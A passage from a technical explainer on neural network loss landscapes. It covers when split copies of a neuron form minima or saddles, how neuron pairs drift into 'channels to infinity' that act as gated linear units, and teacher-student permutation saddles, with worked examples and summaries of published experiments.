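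As λ changes, the incoming weights stay fixed and the two outgoing weights change by equal and opposite amounts. The line crosses the equal-neuron subspace at λ = ½, where both copies have outgoing weight a/2. Swapping the copies exchanges λ and 1 − λ, so the two halves of the line are mirror images. At any other λ, the copies have different outgoing weights, so permutation symmetry does not keep their incoming weights equal, and a change in the training data would generally make those weights differ.

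Other ways to widen a network without changing its output do not generally preserve stationarity. One is to add a neuron with arbitrary incoming weights w′ and an outgoing weight of zero. The slope with respect to that outgoing weight is Σ eₖ σ(w′·xₖ), which need not be zero. It is zero if w′ equals the incoming weights of an existing neuron, in which case the new neuron is a copy with a share of 0.

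### How the loss changes when the copies separate

To tell minima from saddles, we need to know what the loss does when the copies move apart. Call their shares λ₀ and λ₁, and let their incoming weights move by d₀ and d₁, with λ₀d₀ + λ₁d₁ = 0. This condition keeps the weighted average of the incoming weights at w. Together the copies now contribute

λ₀aσ((w + d₀)·x) + λ₁aσ((w + d₁)·x)

Expanding σ around w·x gives the original contribution aσ(w·x), a first-order term proportional to λ₀d₀ + λ₁d₁, and a second-order term. The first-order term is zero by the condition just imposed, so the output changes by approximately

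½ a σ″(w·x) [λ₀(d₀·x)² + λ₁(d₁·x)²]

To find the change in the loss, multiply this by the error on each example and add up the results. (The squares of the output changes also enter the loss, but they are of fourth order in the distances.) The result involves only one matrix:

H = a Σ eₖ σ″(wᵀxₖ) xₖxₖᵀ

Ding and colleagues call H the inner Hessian of the neuron. It is one of two parts of the ordinary Hessian with respect to w. The other part, a² Σ σ′(wᵀxₖ)² xₖxₖᵀ, has no negative eigenvalues and measures how strongly the output responds to changes in w. If the original neuron moves on its own, both parts contribute to the curvature of the loss, so the neuron can be at a minimum even though H has negative eigenvalues. When the copies separate around a fixed average, their first-order effects on the output cancel and only H contributes.

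Now suppose the copies move along a single direction in which H has curvature h. The change in the loss is ½h(λ₀d₀² + λ₁d₁²), where d₀ and d₁ are now signed distances along that direction. The condition gives d₁ = −(λ₀/λ₁)d₀. Substituting this and using λ₀ + λ₁ = 1 gives

change in loss ≈ ½ · h · d₀² · λ₀/λ₁

Whether the loss rises or falls depends on the sign of h and on whether the shares have the same sign. Take h = 1 and d₀ = 0.1. With shares (0.5, 0.5), the loss rises by 0.005. With shares (1.5, −0.5), the ratio λ₀/λ₁ is −3, and the loss falls by 0.015. If the narrow network was at a minimum and h is 1 in every direction, the copies with equal shares are at a minimum and the copies with shares 1.5 and −0.5 are at a saddle. If h is −1 in every direction, the copies with equal shares are at a saddle and the copies with shares 1.5 and −0.5 are at a minimum.

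The rule is easier to picture in terms of the distance s between the two sets of incoming weights. Since d₀ = λ₁s up to a sign, the change in the loss is ½ · h · λ(1 − λ) · s². The curvature in the direction that separates the copies is therefore proportional to λ(1 − λ). It is largest at λ = ½, falls to zero at λ = 0 and λ = 1, and has the opposite sign beyond those points. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, computed Hessian eigenvalues along such a line and found this sign change. At λ = 0 and λ = 1, as many eigenvalues as the neuron has incoming weights passed through zero together.

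At those two points, one copy has an outgoing weight of zero, so changing its incoming weights to some nearby w′ does not affect the loss. If Σ eₖ σ(w′·xₖ) is then nonzero, giving that copy a small outgoing weight of the right sign lowers the loss. For a network with one output, this makes the point a non-strict saddle, since the loss falls only through third-order terms.

### A neuron that fits three points

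A network with one neuron, one input and no bias is small enough to check by hand. In this example, the activation function is the exponential, so f(x) = a·exp(wx), and the training inputs are −1, 0 and 1.

Suppose the targets are 1, 0 and 1, a U shape. With w = 0 and a = 2/3, the network outputs 2/3 everywhere, and its errors are −1/3, 2/3 and −1/3. The loss has zero slope in both a and w. Its curvature is 3 in a and 4/9 in w, with no mixed term, so the point is a local minimum. The 4/9 is the sum of 8/9 from the part that is never negative and −4/9 from the inner Hessian.

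Now suppose the targets are 0, 1 and 0, which form a bump. The network settles at w = 0 and a = 1/3, again a local minimum with a loss of 1/3, but the inner Hessian is now +2/9. The table gives the exact change in the loss, rounded to four decimals, when the neuron is split and the copies move apart with d₀ = 0.1.

| Targets | Inner Hessian | Shares (0.5, 0.5) | Shares (1.5, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
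| 1, 0, 1 | −4/9 | −0.0022 | +0.0068 |
| 0, 1, 0 | +2/9 | +0.0011 | −0.0033 |

The shapes of the curves explain the signs. Two exponentials with positive outgoing weights always add up to a curve that bends upwards. This bend improves the fit to the U and worsens the fit to the bump, so the equal pair is at a saddle for the U and at a minimum for the bump. The sum can bend downwards only if one of the outgoing weights is negative, as with the shares (1.5, −0.5).

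For the bump, two equal neurons are therefore at a local minimum that is not global. The last entry of the table shows that the wider network can reach a lower loss, but gradient flow that starts close enough to the equal pair does not reach it.

### Any number of copies

Fukumizu and Amari classified the points on the line for one extra neuron and a single output. Fukumizu and colleagues extended the result to any number of copies, assuming that the narrow network's minimum has positive curvature in every direction. Ding and colleagues dropped that assumption and also covered shares of exactly zero. They considered networks with one hidden layer, a twice continuously differentiable activation function, one output and squared loss, with the narrow network at a local minimum with nonzero loss.

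| Inner Hessian of the original neuron | Shares that give a local minimum | All other shares |
|---|---|---|
| Positive definite (all eigenvalues positive) | every share positive | saddle |
| Negative definite (all eigenvalues negative) | exactly one share positive, every other share negative | saddle |
| Indefinite (eigenvalues of both signs) | none | saddle |

The proof for a positive definite inner Hessian compares the wide network with the narrow one. After any small change, the copies can be merged back into one neuron whose outgoing weight is the sum of theirs and whose incoming weights are the average of theirs, weighted by the shares. The narrow network with this merged neuron is close to its own minimum, so its loss is no lower than the original loss. Splitting the merged neuron back into the changed copies spreads their incoming weights around the average. When the shares are positive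 and the inner Hessian is positive definite, this cannot lower the loss, for the same reason that the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average.

The negative definite case reduces to the positive one. For example, the shares 1.5, −0.3 and −0.2 arise from two successive splits. The first produces shares of 1.5 and −0.5, and the second divides the −0.5 copy into fractions of 0.6 and 0.4. The first split gives a minimum by the two-copy rule. The inner Hessian of the −0.5 copy is −0.5 times the original, which is negative definite, so the copy's Hessian is positive definite and dividing the copy into positive fractions preserves the minimum.

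Groups of copies also explain the saddles. Suppose the shares are 0.7, 0.7 and −0.4. If h is positive, moving the two positive copies as one gives a pair with shares of 1.4 and −0.4, and separating that pair lowers the loss. If h is negative, separating the two positive copies lowers the loss. Shares with at least two positive and at least one negative therefore give a saddle whenever the inner Hessian is not zero. Ding and colleagues point out that, with three or more copies, such shares make up a positive fraction of all possible choices. With two copies, a saddle is guaranteed only at the points where one copy has a share of zero.

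If the narrow network is at a saddle, every way of splitting a neuron gives a saddle in the wider network. Any change that lowers the narrow network's loss has an equivalent in the wider one, where each copy's incoming weights change as the original neuron's would and the change in the outgoing weight is divided among the copies.

The squared loss is an upward-opening parabola in any single outgoing weight, or constant in that weight if the neuron outputs zero on all the training data. Ding and colleagues use this to show that the loss has a local maximum only where it is constant in all directions. Every other stationary point is therefore either a minimum or a saddle.

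Equal copies of a neuron have equal positive shares, so the classification depends only on the inner Hessian. A minimum of the narrower network remains a minimum if the inner Hessian is positive definite, and becomes a strict saddle if the inner Hessian has any negative eigenvalue.

### Why several outputs usually leave only saddles

A network with one output can have local minima at which two neurons are equal, but when there are several outputs, training can usually reduce the loss further by making the two neurons differ.

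A neuron that feeds M outputs has M outgoing weights, a¹ to aᴹ, and each output has its own errors. Let eₖᵐ be the error of output m on example k. For each output, define the vector

Fᵐ = Σ eₖᵐ σ′(w·xₖ) xₖ

This vector gives the direction in which training on that output alone would move the incoming weights, up to the sign and size of aᵐ. At a stationary point, the sum of all the aᵐFᵐ is zero. If there is only one output and its outgoing weight is not zero, F must be zero. If there are several outputs, the vectors Fᵐ can be large, because the contributions aᵐFᵐ from different outputs can cancel.

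If F¹ is not zero, the split point cannot be a minimum, whatever the shares and whatever the inner Hessian. Starting from any split, we can add a small amount t to one copy's weight to output 1 and subtract t from the other's. The copies still respond identically, so the output and the loss do not change. But the slope of the loss with respect to the incoming weights is now tF¹ for one copy and −tF¹ for the other, so a small step downhill lowers the loss. Since t can be as small as we like, there are points with lower loss arbitrarily close to the split point.

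An exponential neuron with two outputs also illustrates this. The targets are 0, 1 and 2 for the first output and 2, 1 and 0 for the second. With w = 0 and both outgoing weights equal to 1, both outputs are a constant 1. This is a local minimum of the narrow network, with a loss of 2. The first output's targets rise and the second's fall, so F is −2 for the first and +2 for the second. Splitting the neuron lets the loss drop to about 1.92, with an incoming weight of 0.1 and outgoing weights of 0.6 and 0.4 for one copy, and an incoming weight of −0.1 and outgoing weights of 0.4 and 0.6 for the other.

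Fukumizu and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for networks with one hidden layer, at least two linear outputs and no share equal to zero. A minimum of the narrow network becomes a saddle for all such shares if the inner Hessian, now summed over the outputs, has eigenvalues of both signs. The same holds if this Hessian is positive or negative definite and at least one Fᵐ is not zero.

The conditions in their theorem are stronger than necessary. In the example with two outputs, the inner Hessian is zero, so neither condition holds, yet the point is a saddle. Shifting outgoing weight between the copies leaves the output unchanged, so the wide network's Hessian has zero curvature in that direction. But the mixed second derivative between such a shift and a separation of the incoming weights is proportional to F. A 2 × 2 block with diagonal entries 0 and g and off-diagonal entries f has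 determinant −f². If f is nonzero, the determinant is negative, so one eigenvalue is negative and the other positive, whatever the value of g. A single nonzero Fᵐ is therefore enough to make the split a strict saddle.

F is rarely zero because too many equations would have to hold at once. Suppose a network is trained with squared loss, and one of its neurons has 784 pixel inputs and a bias and feeds ten outputs. The ten vectors Fᵐ, one per output, have 7,850 entries in total, and all of them must be zero. The stationarity condition on the incoming weights supplies 785 equations, so another 7,065 would have to hold by coincidence. One exception is a network that fits every training example exactly. Its errors are all zero, so every Fᵐ and the inner Hessian are zero too, and every split is a global minimum because the loss cannot go below zero.

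The number of outputs also affects which splits are stationary. In the proof for the line of stationary points, each copy takes the same share of the original neuron's weight to every output. If a copy instead takes 60% of the weight to one output and 40% of the weight to another, the network's output is unchanged, but the slopes are generally not zero, and the escape relies on these nonzero slopes.

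### ReLU neurons

The inner Hessian contains σ″, which for ReLU is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it is undefined. If no training example falls on a neuron's kink, the neuron's inner Hessian is zero and the classification above does not apply.

Suppose the network has one output, and the copies have outgoing weights a₀ and a₁ and incoming weights w₀ and w₁, all close to their values at the split. On every training example that activates the neuron, the copies contribute (a₀w₀ + a₁w₁)·x. If the original outgoing weight was not zero, a single neuron with outgoing weight a₀ + a₁ and incoming weights (a₀w₀ + a₁w₁)/(a₀ + a₁) contributes the same and lies close to the original neuron. So near the split, the narrow network can match the wide network's outputs on the training data while staying near its own minimum. However the outgoing weight is shared between the copies, the result is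 therefore a local minimum, and there are no stretches of saddles as there are for smooth activations.

Fukumizu and colleagues prove the part of this result that also holds with several outputs, which is that small separations of the incoming weights around their weighted average leave the output unchanged on every training example. With several outputs, however, the copies can still specialise. The Hessian has a zero diagonal block for shifts of outgoing weight, another for separations, and F as the off-diagonal block coupling the two, so its nonzero eigenvalues come in pairs of opposite sign. If F is not zero, the split is therefore a saddle, as it is for smooth activations.

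In ReLU networks, there is also a way to add neurons that always preserves a minimum, even with several outputs. If a neuron's total input is negative on every training example, it outputs zero on all of them, even after small changes to its incoming weights, so its outgoing weights don't affect the training loss. Fukumizu and colleagues call such neurons inactive and show that adding them to a network at a minimum gives a minimum that is flat in all the new weights. A tanh neuron with zero incoming weights also outputs zero, but even a tiny change to those weights can make its output nonzero.

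To test whether this affects performance on new data, Fukumizu and colleagues trained networks with five hidden neurons to fit ten noisy points, until the squared error was below 10⁻²⁹. They then added inactive neurons and randomly perturbed all the weights. Averaged over 1,000 trials, the error on new inputs grew with the number of added neurons for tanh but not for ReLU. This is roughly what one would expect, because the noise activates the added tanh neurons but leaves most of the added ReLU neurons inactive. The experiment provides little evidence about copied neurons because the added neurons were inactive.

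### Deeper networks

For a neuron in a deep network, the neurons of the next layer play the role of the outputs. Most hidden layers feed many neurons, so the argument about specialisation applies to them as well. Martinelli and colleagues describe the corresponding theorem from *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks* (Petzka and Sminchisescu, 2018). For a split to be a local minimum, the theorem requires the inner Hessian to be definite and a second matrix to be zero. This second matrix, which plays the role of F, has one row for each neuron in the previous layer and one column for each neuron in the next. According to Martinelli and colleagues, Petzka and Sminchisescu consider it extremely unlikely that both conditions hold in practice.

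Building on Fukumizu and Amari's construction, Petzka and Sminchisescu prove that networks of any width, including deep ones, can have local minima that are not global. The result holds for a class of activation functions that includes the sigmoid. It refutes Nguyen and Hein's conjecture that all local minima of certain extremely wide networks are global.

However, Petzka and Sminchisescu call the regions that contain these minima non-attracting, because a path leads from each region to a global minimum without the loss ever rising. The bump example shows how such a path begins along flat directions. The equal pair is at a minimum, and so is every split with two positive shares. The loss stays constant as λ moves from ½ past 1, but beyond 1 the points are saddles from which the loss can fall. Petzka and Sminchisescu find that every local minimum belongs to such a region in sufficiently wide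 networks without a narrow layer in the middle.

Training may not follow the path out of the segment. The slope along the line is exactly zero, and at λ = ½ the nearest point where training could leave the segment is half the original outgoing weight away. Gradient flow that has converged to a minimum in the middle of the segment stays there, even though the region as a whole is called non-attracting.

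### Cases that the theorems leave open

For a smooth network with one output, a definite or indefinite inner Hessian determines whether the stationary points created by copying a neuron are local minima or saddles. This can remain undecided only when some of the inner Hessian's eigenvalues are zero.

Suppose the inner Hessian has positive and zero eigenvalues but no negative ones. The results of Ding and colleagues show that any split with a negative or zero share is a saddle. They don't determine whether a split with only positive shares is a minimum or a saddle, and the inner Hessian alone isn't enough to decide. In the bump example, adding a bias b to the neuron creates a zero eigenvalue. But exp(wx + b) is exp(b)·exp(wx), so the bias only rescales the outgoing weight, which the network could already do, and the equal pair remains at a minimum.

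In other cases with a zero eigenvalue, the same shares give saddles. Suppose the copies separate along a unit vector u for which the inner curvature is zero but the third-order term, T = a Σ eₖ σ‴(w·xₖ)(u·xₖ)³, is not. The loss then changes by about (T/6)(λ₀d₀³ + λ₁d₁³). With λ₀d₀ + λ₁d₁ = 0, this change is nonzero whenever the shares are unequal and neither is zero. Reversing both displacements flips its sign, so one of the two choices lowers the loss, and all these points are saddles. At λ = ½ the third-order term cancels by symmetry, but there are saddles with the same loss arbitrarily close to that point, so it is not a minimum either.

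If the inner Hessian is entirely zero, Ding and colleagues distinguish two kinds of neuron:

- A neuron is locally effective if arbitrarily small changes to its incoming weights can make Σ eₖ σ(w·xₖ) nonzero, so that its response becomes correlated with the errors. Splitting it then gives a saddle for at least some shares. The proof uses the silent copy described above.
- A neuron is locally constant if small changes to its incoming weights do not alter its response to any training example. Every split then gives a local minimum.

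Some neurons fit neither category. Their response changes when their incoming weights do, but it stays uncorrelated with the errors throughout a small neighbourhood of those weights. Ding and colleagues leave these neurons unclassified. One example is a neuron whose activation is a smoothed ReLU with perfectly straight arms and a curved bend. If every training input falls on one of the arms and at least one falls on the rising arm, the neuron's response can change, but the condition that its slopes are zero keeps it uncorrelated with the errors. The argument for ordinary ReLU neurons then shows that every split is a minimum. It is an open question whether this holds for all such neurons.

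For tanh neurons with biases, the gap contains only global minima. The function Σ eₖ tanh(w·xₖ), with the bias included in w, is analytic, so if it is zero throughout a small neighbourhood, it is zero for every w. Shifted copies of tanh are linearly independent, so the errors eₖ at each distinct input must add up to zero. The network therefore outputs the average target at every input. This gives the lowest possible squared loss on the training data, so every split is a global minimum. In all other cases the neuron is locally effective, and some split of it is a saddle.

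These theorems don't establish how often a trained network has a neuron with a definite inner Hessian. The matrix depends on the errors that remain after training, the curvature of the activation function at each example, and the inputs. Martinelli and colleagues note that determining whether it is definite is difficult in general.

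## Networks of one to five neurons trained to convergence

Theory gives the conditions under which two copies of a neuron sit at a minimum, but not how often training ends there. Martinelli and colleagues measured how often it does by training thousands of very small networks from random starting weights until the networks stopped improving. Duplicated neurons remained at the end of 10% to 30% of the runs without biases, and almost none of the runs with biases. Many runs ended instead in a state that is easy to mistake for duplication, in which the incoming weights of two neurons become equal while their outgoing weights grow without limit in opposite directions.

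### Counting duplicated neurons

The networks had to fit a surface over two inputs:

log₁₀[(1 − x₁)² + 3(x₂ − x₁² + 1)² + 0.1]

This is the logarithm of a modified Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem for optimisation methods. Martinelli and colleagues chose it because its complicated, lopsided shape leads networks to many different solutions. They rescaled it to mean zero and standard deviation one and sampled it on a regular grid of 10,000 points. Their activation function, sigmoid(4z) + softplus(z), is lopsided too, so it lacks the sign-flip symmetry of tanh. (Softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), is a smooth version of ReLU.)

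Each network had one output and a single hidden layer of one to five neurons. The number of runs doubled with each added neuron, from 100 for one neuron to 1,600 for five, or 3,100 in all. A differential-equation solver followed gradient flow on all 10,000 points at once, so there was no batch noise and no learning rate. Runs of the same size differed only in their starting weights. The gradient was extremely small at the endpoints, and the Hessian had no negative eigenvalues there.

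Networks of different widths often stopped at exactly the same loss, which suggested that they computed the same function. The weights confirmed this. At least two neurons in the wider network had equal incoming weights, so a narrower network could compute the same function. Between 10% and 30% of runs ended with such duplicate neurons, depending on the width.

These endpoints lie on the line of stationary points that neuron splitting creates, in a stretch where the points are minima. Martinelli and colleagues confusingly call such a stretch a plateau saddle, because strict saddles border it. The two neurons need not share the outgoing weight equally. In a smaller example with two neurons, gradient flow stopped where one copy had 65% of the outgoing weight and the other 35%, which puts the pair outside the equal-neuron subspace.

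To test whether the stretch attracts training, Martinelli and colleagues took a trained network with two neurons and split the one with the negative outgoing weight, using many different shares. They then moved the weights by 10⁻⁷ along the direction of lowest curvature and restarted gradient flow. The network stayed on the line when both shares were positive, but left it and ended at another minimum when one share was negative. The theory predicts this behaviour for a neuron with a positive definite inner Hessian.

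### What biases change

When Martinelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with a bias for each neuron, networks of different widths hardly ever converged to the same loss, and duplicated neurons almost disappeared.

A bias is one more incoming weight, which may explain part of the drop but seems too weak to explain all of it. With two inputs and no bias, the inner Hessian is a 2 × 2 matrix. With a bias it is 3 × 3, and it can be definite only if the 2 × 2 block for the two inputs is definite and a further condition holds. If the sign of each eigenvalue were an independent coin flip, the chance of all the signs agreeing would fall only from one half to one quarter. Biases also change which minima the narrower networks have. Martinelli and colleagues report that they observed the near-disappearance, but they do not derive it.

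The figure of 10% to 30% therefore applies to an unusual kind of network. Nearly all fully connected networks used in practice have biases, and most have several outputs or layers, which make stable copies rarer still. The experiment does show that gradient flow can reach such copies from ordinary random weights, without noise or weight decay to push the neurons together.

Both with and without biases, a substantial number of runs did not settle at any finite point. Their weights kept growing until the parameter vector reached a length of 1,000, beyond which Martinelli and colleagues applied a penalty to limit growth.

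### Two neurons that drift to infinity

Some of these runaway runs follow what Martinelli and colleagues call channels to infinity. In a channel, the incoming weights of two neurons approach each other while their outgoing weights grow in opposite directions, and the loss keeps falling, but extremely slowly.

One of their examples starts from a network with four inputs and three neurons at a minimum. They split one neuron with shares of 1.5 and −0.5, which gave a saddle, and then moved the weights by 10⁻⁵ in each direction along the most negative curvature. In one direction, gradient flow reached an ordinary minimum. In the other, many weights changed at first, and then nearly all the movement was in the two outgoing weights, parallel to the line of split points. This channel lies some distance from the line because the other weights had moved substantially before the network entered the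 channel.

A little algebra shows what the pair computes. Let w be the average of the two incoming weight vectors and d half their difference, so that w₁ = w + d and w₂ = w − d. Let c = a₁ + a₂ be the total outgoing weight. The contribution of the pair, a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x), is then exactly

(c/2) · [σ((w + d)·x) + σ((w − d)·x)] + ((a₁ − a₂)/2) · [σ((w + d)·x) − σ((w − d)·x)]

As d shrinks, the first bracket approaches 2σ(w·x), so the first term becomes the output of a single neuron with outgoing weight c. The second bracket is the difference between σ at two nearby points. It is approximately 2(d·x)σ′(w·x), the distance between the points times the slope of σ, and it goes to zero with d. But if a₁ − a₂ grows as fast as d shrinks, the vector v = (a₁ − a₂)d stays fixed and the second term survives. In the limit, the pair contributes

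c·σ(w·x) + (v·x)·σ′(w·x)

The total c also stays fixed, so a₁ − a₂ can grow without bound only if one outgoing weight goes to plus infinity and the other to minus infinity.

The new term is a gated linear unit, which is a linear function of the input, v·x, scaled by a gate, σ′(w·x). For softplus neurons the gate is the logistic sigmoid, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is the usual gate in networks designed with such units. Fully connected networks are not designed with them, and *Neural networks have minima at infinity. How do they look like?*, an interactive explanation of the result, describes the pair of neurons as "spontaneously learning a computational primitive they were never explicitly given".

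The limit is easy to check with two tanh neurons that have one input and no bias. If their incoming weights both approach 1 while v stays at 1 and c at 0, the limiting function is x·tanh′(x), which equals 0.41997 at x = 1.

| Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Output of the pair at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 and 0.9 | 5 and −5 | 0.42101 |
| 1.01 and 0.99 | 50 and −50 | 0.41998 |
| 1.001 and 0.999 | 500 and −500 | 0.41997 |

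In the second row, the output is the small difference between two large contributions, about 38.29 and 37.87. Each time the gap d shrinks tenfold, the error shrinks about a hundredfold, because the terms proportional to d cancel and the leading correction is proportional to d².

### Why the pair looks collapsed

The incoming weights of the two neurons in the last row agree to within 0.2%. The neurons respond almost identically to every input, so a program that looks for redundant neurons by comparing responses or incoming weights would flag them. Merging them in the usual way, by averaging the incoming weights and adding the outgoing weights, gives a neuron with incoming weight 1 and outgoing weight 0, which contributes nothing to the output.

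The original pair contributes x·tanh′(x), which rises to a peak of about 0.45 near x = 0.77, falls back towards zero for larger x, and has a matching dip on the negative side. A single tanh neuron without a bias can only increase or only decrease as x grows, so it cannot replace the pair, even though the second neuron looks redundant.

Pruning rules that rely on incoming weights have the same weakness. *Adaptive Neuron Apoptosis for Accelerating Deep Learning on Large Scale Systems* (2016), for instance, proposes removing sigmoid neurons whose incoming weights are nearly identical to those of another neuron. This is safe when the outgoing weights are moderate, but in a channel they are so large that even a tiny mismatch between the incoming weights has a substantial effect on the network's output.

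The vector v distinguishes a channel from true copies. It is zero for true copies, because their incoming weights are equal and their outgoing weights are finite, but in a channel it approaches a nonzero value as the incoming weights approach each other. Opposite signs alone do not identify a channel, since true copies can also have shares such as 1.5 and −0.5.

Martinelli and colleagues give an example in which training on one task can end in either true copies or a channel. Two neurons with one input, no biases and an S-shaped activation function (erf) fit a curve that rises in two steps separated by a nearly level shelf. Gradient flow has three kinds of stable endpoint. One consists of true copies, including the pair with shares of 65% and 35%. The other two are channels, one of which leads to the lowest loss the network can achieve. A single S-shaped curve through the origin has no shelf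 in the middle, but adding a multiple of x·σ′(wx) produces one.

So this network can reach its best solution only in the limit of infinite weights. This depends on the network having no biases. The target is the sum of two erf neurons with biases of 2.5 and −2.5, so two neurons with biases could match it exactly at finite weights.

### How often runs enter a channel

For a broader count, Martinelli and colleagues trained 4,420 networks with biases, all from ordinary random starting weights. Most had 2, 4, 8 or 16 inputs and one hidden layer of 2, 4, 8 or 16 neurons. The others had two or three hidden layers of four neurons each. The five datasets were a version of the Rosenbrock task that allows any number of inputs and four sets of random surfaces drawn from Gaussian processes, ranging from gentle to very bumpy. They trained each combination of network and task from 50 different starts.

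They counted a run as a channel if it met three conditions:

- The length of the parameter vector exceeded 1,000.
- The cosine distance between the incoming weights of at least one pair of neurons was below 0.001, which means an angle of less than about 2.6 degrees.
- More than 90% of the weight updates, measured by length, lay in the directions that belong to the channel.

The third condition excludes networks in which two neurons happen to be similar while the growth takes place elsewhere.

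Runs entered channels with substantial probability on all five datasets, and more often on bumpier surfaces. This is consistent with channels giving the network the slope of the activation function, which is more sharply localised than the function itself and helps with local detail. Training losses had about the same spread in runs that ended in channels as in those that ended at finite minima, so entering a channel had no clear advantage or disadvantage. These runs produced almost no exact duplicates.

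Channels also formed with sigmoid and erf neurons. In networks with three hidden layers, they appeared in every layer, sometimes in several layers at once, although Martinelli and colleagues applied only the first two conditions when counting these. Some channels involved three or more neurons. Three neurons can also approximate the second derivative of the activation function if some outgoing weights grow in proportion to 1/d² rather than 1/d.

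ReLU is harder to assess because, on a finite dataset, its loss has creases where gradient flow can get stuck. The creases vanish in the limit of infinite data, and Martinelli and colleagues show that channels can then exist. Their example is a function that equals x₂ where x₁ is positive and equals zero elsewhere, which two ReLU neurons can approach but not represent exactly.

### Flat along the channel, steep across it

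A channel becomes flatter and steeper at the same time. Along it, the loss exceeds its limiting value by an amount proportional to d², while the outgoing weights grow as 1/d. The slope of the loss with respect to these weights is therefore proportional to d³. Gradient flow moves at a speed equal to the slope, so making the weights ten times larger takes about 10,000 times as long. The solvers never stopped inside a channel, but 1/d did not get past a few hundred with a reasonable amount of computation.

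Across the channel, the curvature grows as 1/d². In the tanh example with outgoing weights of 50 and −50, moving one incoming weight by 0.01 changes the output at x = 1 by about 0.21, half of what the pair contributes. With outgoing weights of 500 and −500, the same move changes the output by about 2.1. The measured Hessian eigenvalues are consistent with this. In the channels on one of the Gaussian-process datasets, the largest eigenvalue was higher than at finite minima and rose during training, while the smallest was close to zero.

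The steepness stops ordinary training early. Gradient descent with learning rate η becomes unstable along any direction whose curvature exceeds 2/η, so training can't follow the channel past the point where the largest curvature reaches that value. The smallest gap it can reach is therefore proportional to √η, which means that a learning rate 100 times smaller reduces this gap only tenfold. In the task with two erf neurons, Martinelli and colleagues ran SGD and Adam for about 50,000 epochs with batches of 16. Both easily reached the entrance to a channel but stalled soon afterwards.

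A network that stops there has finite weights and a loss that barely changes, so it looks like an ordinary flat minimum. It may still get most of the benefit. In the table above, the pair with outgoing weights of only 5 and −5 is within 0.3% of its limit at x = 1.

### Do the channels really have no end?

The first condition for a channel is that the weights reach the limit of 1,000, but a run could in principle pass that limit and still converge further out. Kranz, Gallon and colleagues (2025) prove in *SAD Neural Networks* that for common smooth activation functions, gradient flow must either converge to a stationary point or diverge to infinity. A run therefore cannot wander forever in a bounded region, but the theorem does not show whether a particular slow run will converge or diverge.

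To look for an end to the channels, Martinelli and colleagues repeatedly halved the gap between the incoming weights, adjusted the outgoing weights to keep v and c fixed, and let gradient flow settle again. In a network with eight inputs and eight neurons, the loss kept falling, v and c converged, and the error and curvature changed with d at the predicted rates. For the task with two erf neurons, they also calculated that the coefficient of d² in the loss is positive at the end of both channels, so the loss falls as the gap closes. They hypothesize that general networks also have minima at infinity but have not proved it.

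### From sixteen neurons to larger networks

The widest hidden layer in these experiments had 16 neurons. Martinelli and colleagues expect channels in much larger models, including the fully connected layers of transformers, but they call this speculation. Surveying large networks as completely as those with one to five neurons is infeasible because accurate gradient flow solvers require too much computation and the number of distinct minima can grow exponentially with width.

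Exact duplicates are probably seldom stable in large networks that still have sizeable errors. A neuron that receives 784 pixels and a bias has an inner Hessian with 785 eigenvalues, all of which normally need the same sign for its copies to be stable, and several outputs add further conditions. Five neurons could not fit the Rosenbrock surface, whereas large networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, and duplicated neurons then raise the training loss very little. If copies do appear in large networks with sizeable errors, it is unlikely that plain gradient flow carried them into a stable stretch of the split line.

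Channels are more likely to carry over to large networks, because they require only two neurons in the same layer and do not depend on the loss function or the number of layers. Growing weights are also common in large networks. *On the gradient conjecture at infinity* (2026) cites extensive simulations and proofs for particular settings suggesting that the weights of deep networks diverge slowly to infinity in most training. But weights can diverge for other reasons. For example, if a classifier separates its training examples perfectly, scaling up its outputs keeps lowering the usual loss, so the weights can keep growing without any two neurons becoming alike.

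Martinelli and colleagues also point to the groups of similar neurons that Chen and colleagues found in large convolutional networks. This similarity meets only the condition on incoming weights. The neurons would also need large outgoing weights of opposite sign to count as evidence for a channel.

Practical training differs from these runs in ways that matter for both findings. Finite learning rates stop a pair near the entrance of a channel, where its incoming weights may still be too far apart to meet a strict threshold. Weight decay penalizes large outgoing weights, and because the loss falls so slowly along a channel, even a small penalty outweighs the gain. In the task with two erf neurons, weight decay would keep training from reaching the best solution. The gradient-flow runs behind the counts had no gradient noise. The SGD and Adam runs did, but they covered only the task with two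 erf neurons, so these experiments don't establish whether noise generally pushes two neurons apart or pulls them together.

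## Students wider than their teacher: counting collapsed stationary points

A student network with at least as many neurons as its teacher can imitate the teacher exactly, so any training run that ends with a loss above zero has failed. Şimşek and colleagues used this setting to study why students slightly wider than their teacher often fail while much wider students succeed. They suggested that the number of stationary points with copied neurons explains the difference.

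The first experiment used a teacher with two inputs and four sigmoid neurons, each with an outgoing weight of 1, to generate targets at 1,681 points on a square grid. Students of width 5 and width 45 were trained from 50 random starts each, first with Adam on the full dataset and then with a second optimiser that converges to the nearest local minimum. Every width-45 student reached zero loss (below 10⁻¹⁵), but only a fraction of the width-5 students did. In a second experiment, where the teacher had three hidden layers of four neurons, much wider students again always reached zero loss, while slightly wider ones typically did not.

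### Paths between equivalent minima

A student of width 4 reaches zero loss if it has the teacher's neurons in any order, which gives 4! = 24 separate minima. Any path between two of these minima passes through points with higher loss.

*Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* builds such paths by choosing two neurons in the same layer and reducing the distance between their incoming weights in small steps, retraining all the other weights to convergence after each step. When the incoming weights coincide, the outgoing weights can be made equal too without changing the loss. The network is then at a stationary point called a permutation point, and retracing the path with the two neurons exchanged leads to the equivalent minimum.

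The toy test used five ReLU neurons, two inputs and 1,000 random data points. Merging neurons 1 and 3 led to the same configuration and loss as merging neurons 3 and 4, but merging neurons 2 and 5 led to a different configuration with a higher loss. One narrower network can therefore lie between several pairs of equivalent minima.

The MNIST test used networks with two hidden layers of 10, 15, 20 or 25 neurons each, and six random seeds per width. Each student started from the weights of a trained teacher and had to reproduce the teacher's ten outputs while two neurons in its second hidden layer merged. In most cases the loss rose until the permutation point, which suggests that the point is a saddle. In a few cases the path crossed a saddle before reaching that point. The barrier was lower in wider networks, and accuracy on the training images fell only slightly.

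The merged neurons in the MNIST test already had similar incoming weights, so the barrier might be higher for a typical pair. The test also forces the neurons together while the loss rises, whereas gradient flow never increases the loss. The test shows that permutation points exist between minima and can have a low loss, but it is no evidence that training reaches them.

### What one spare neuron does to the minima

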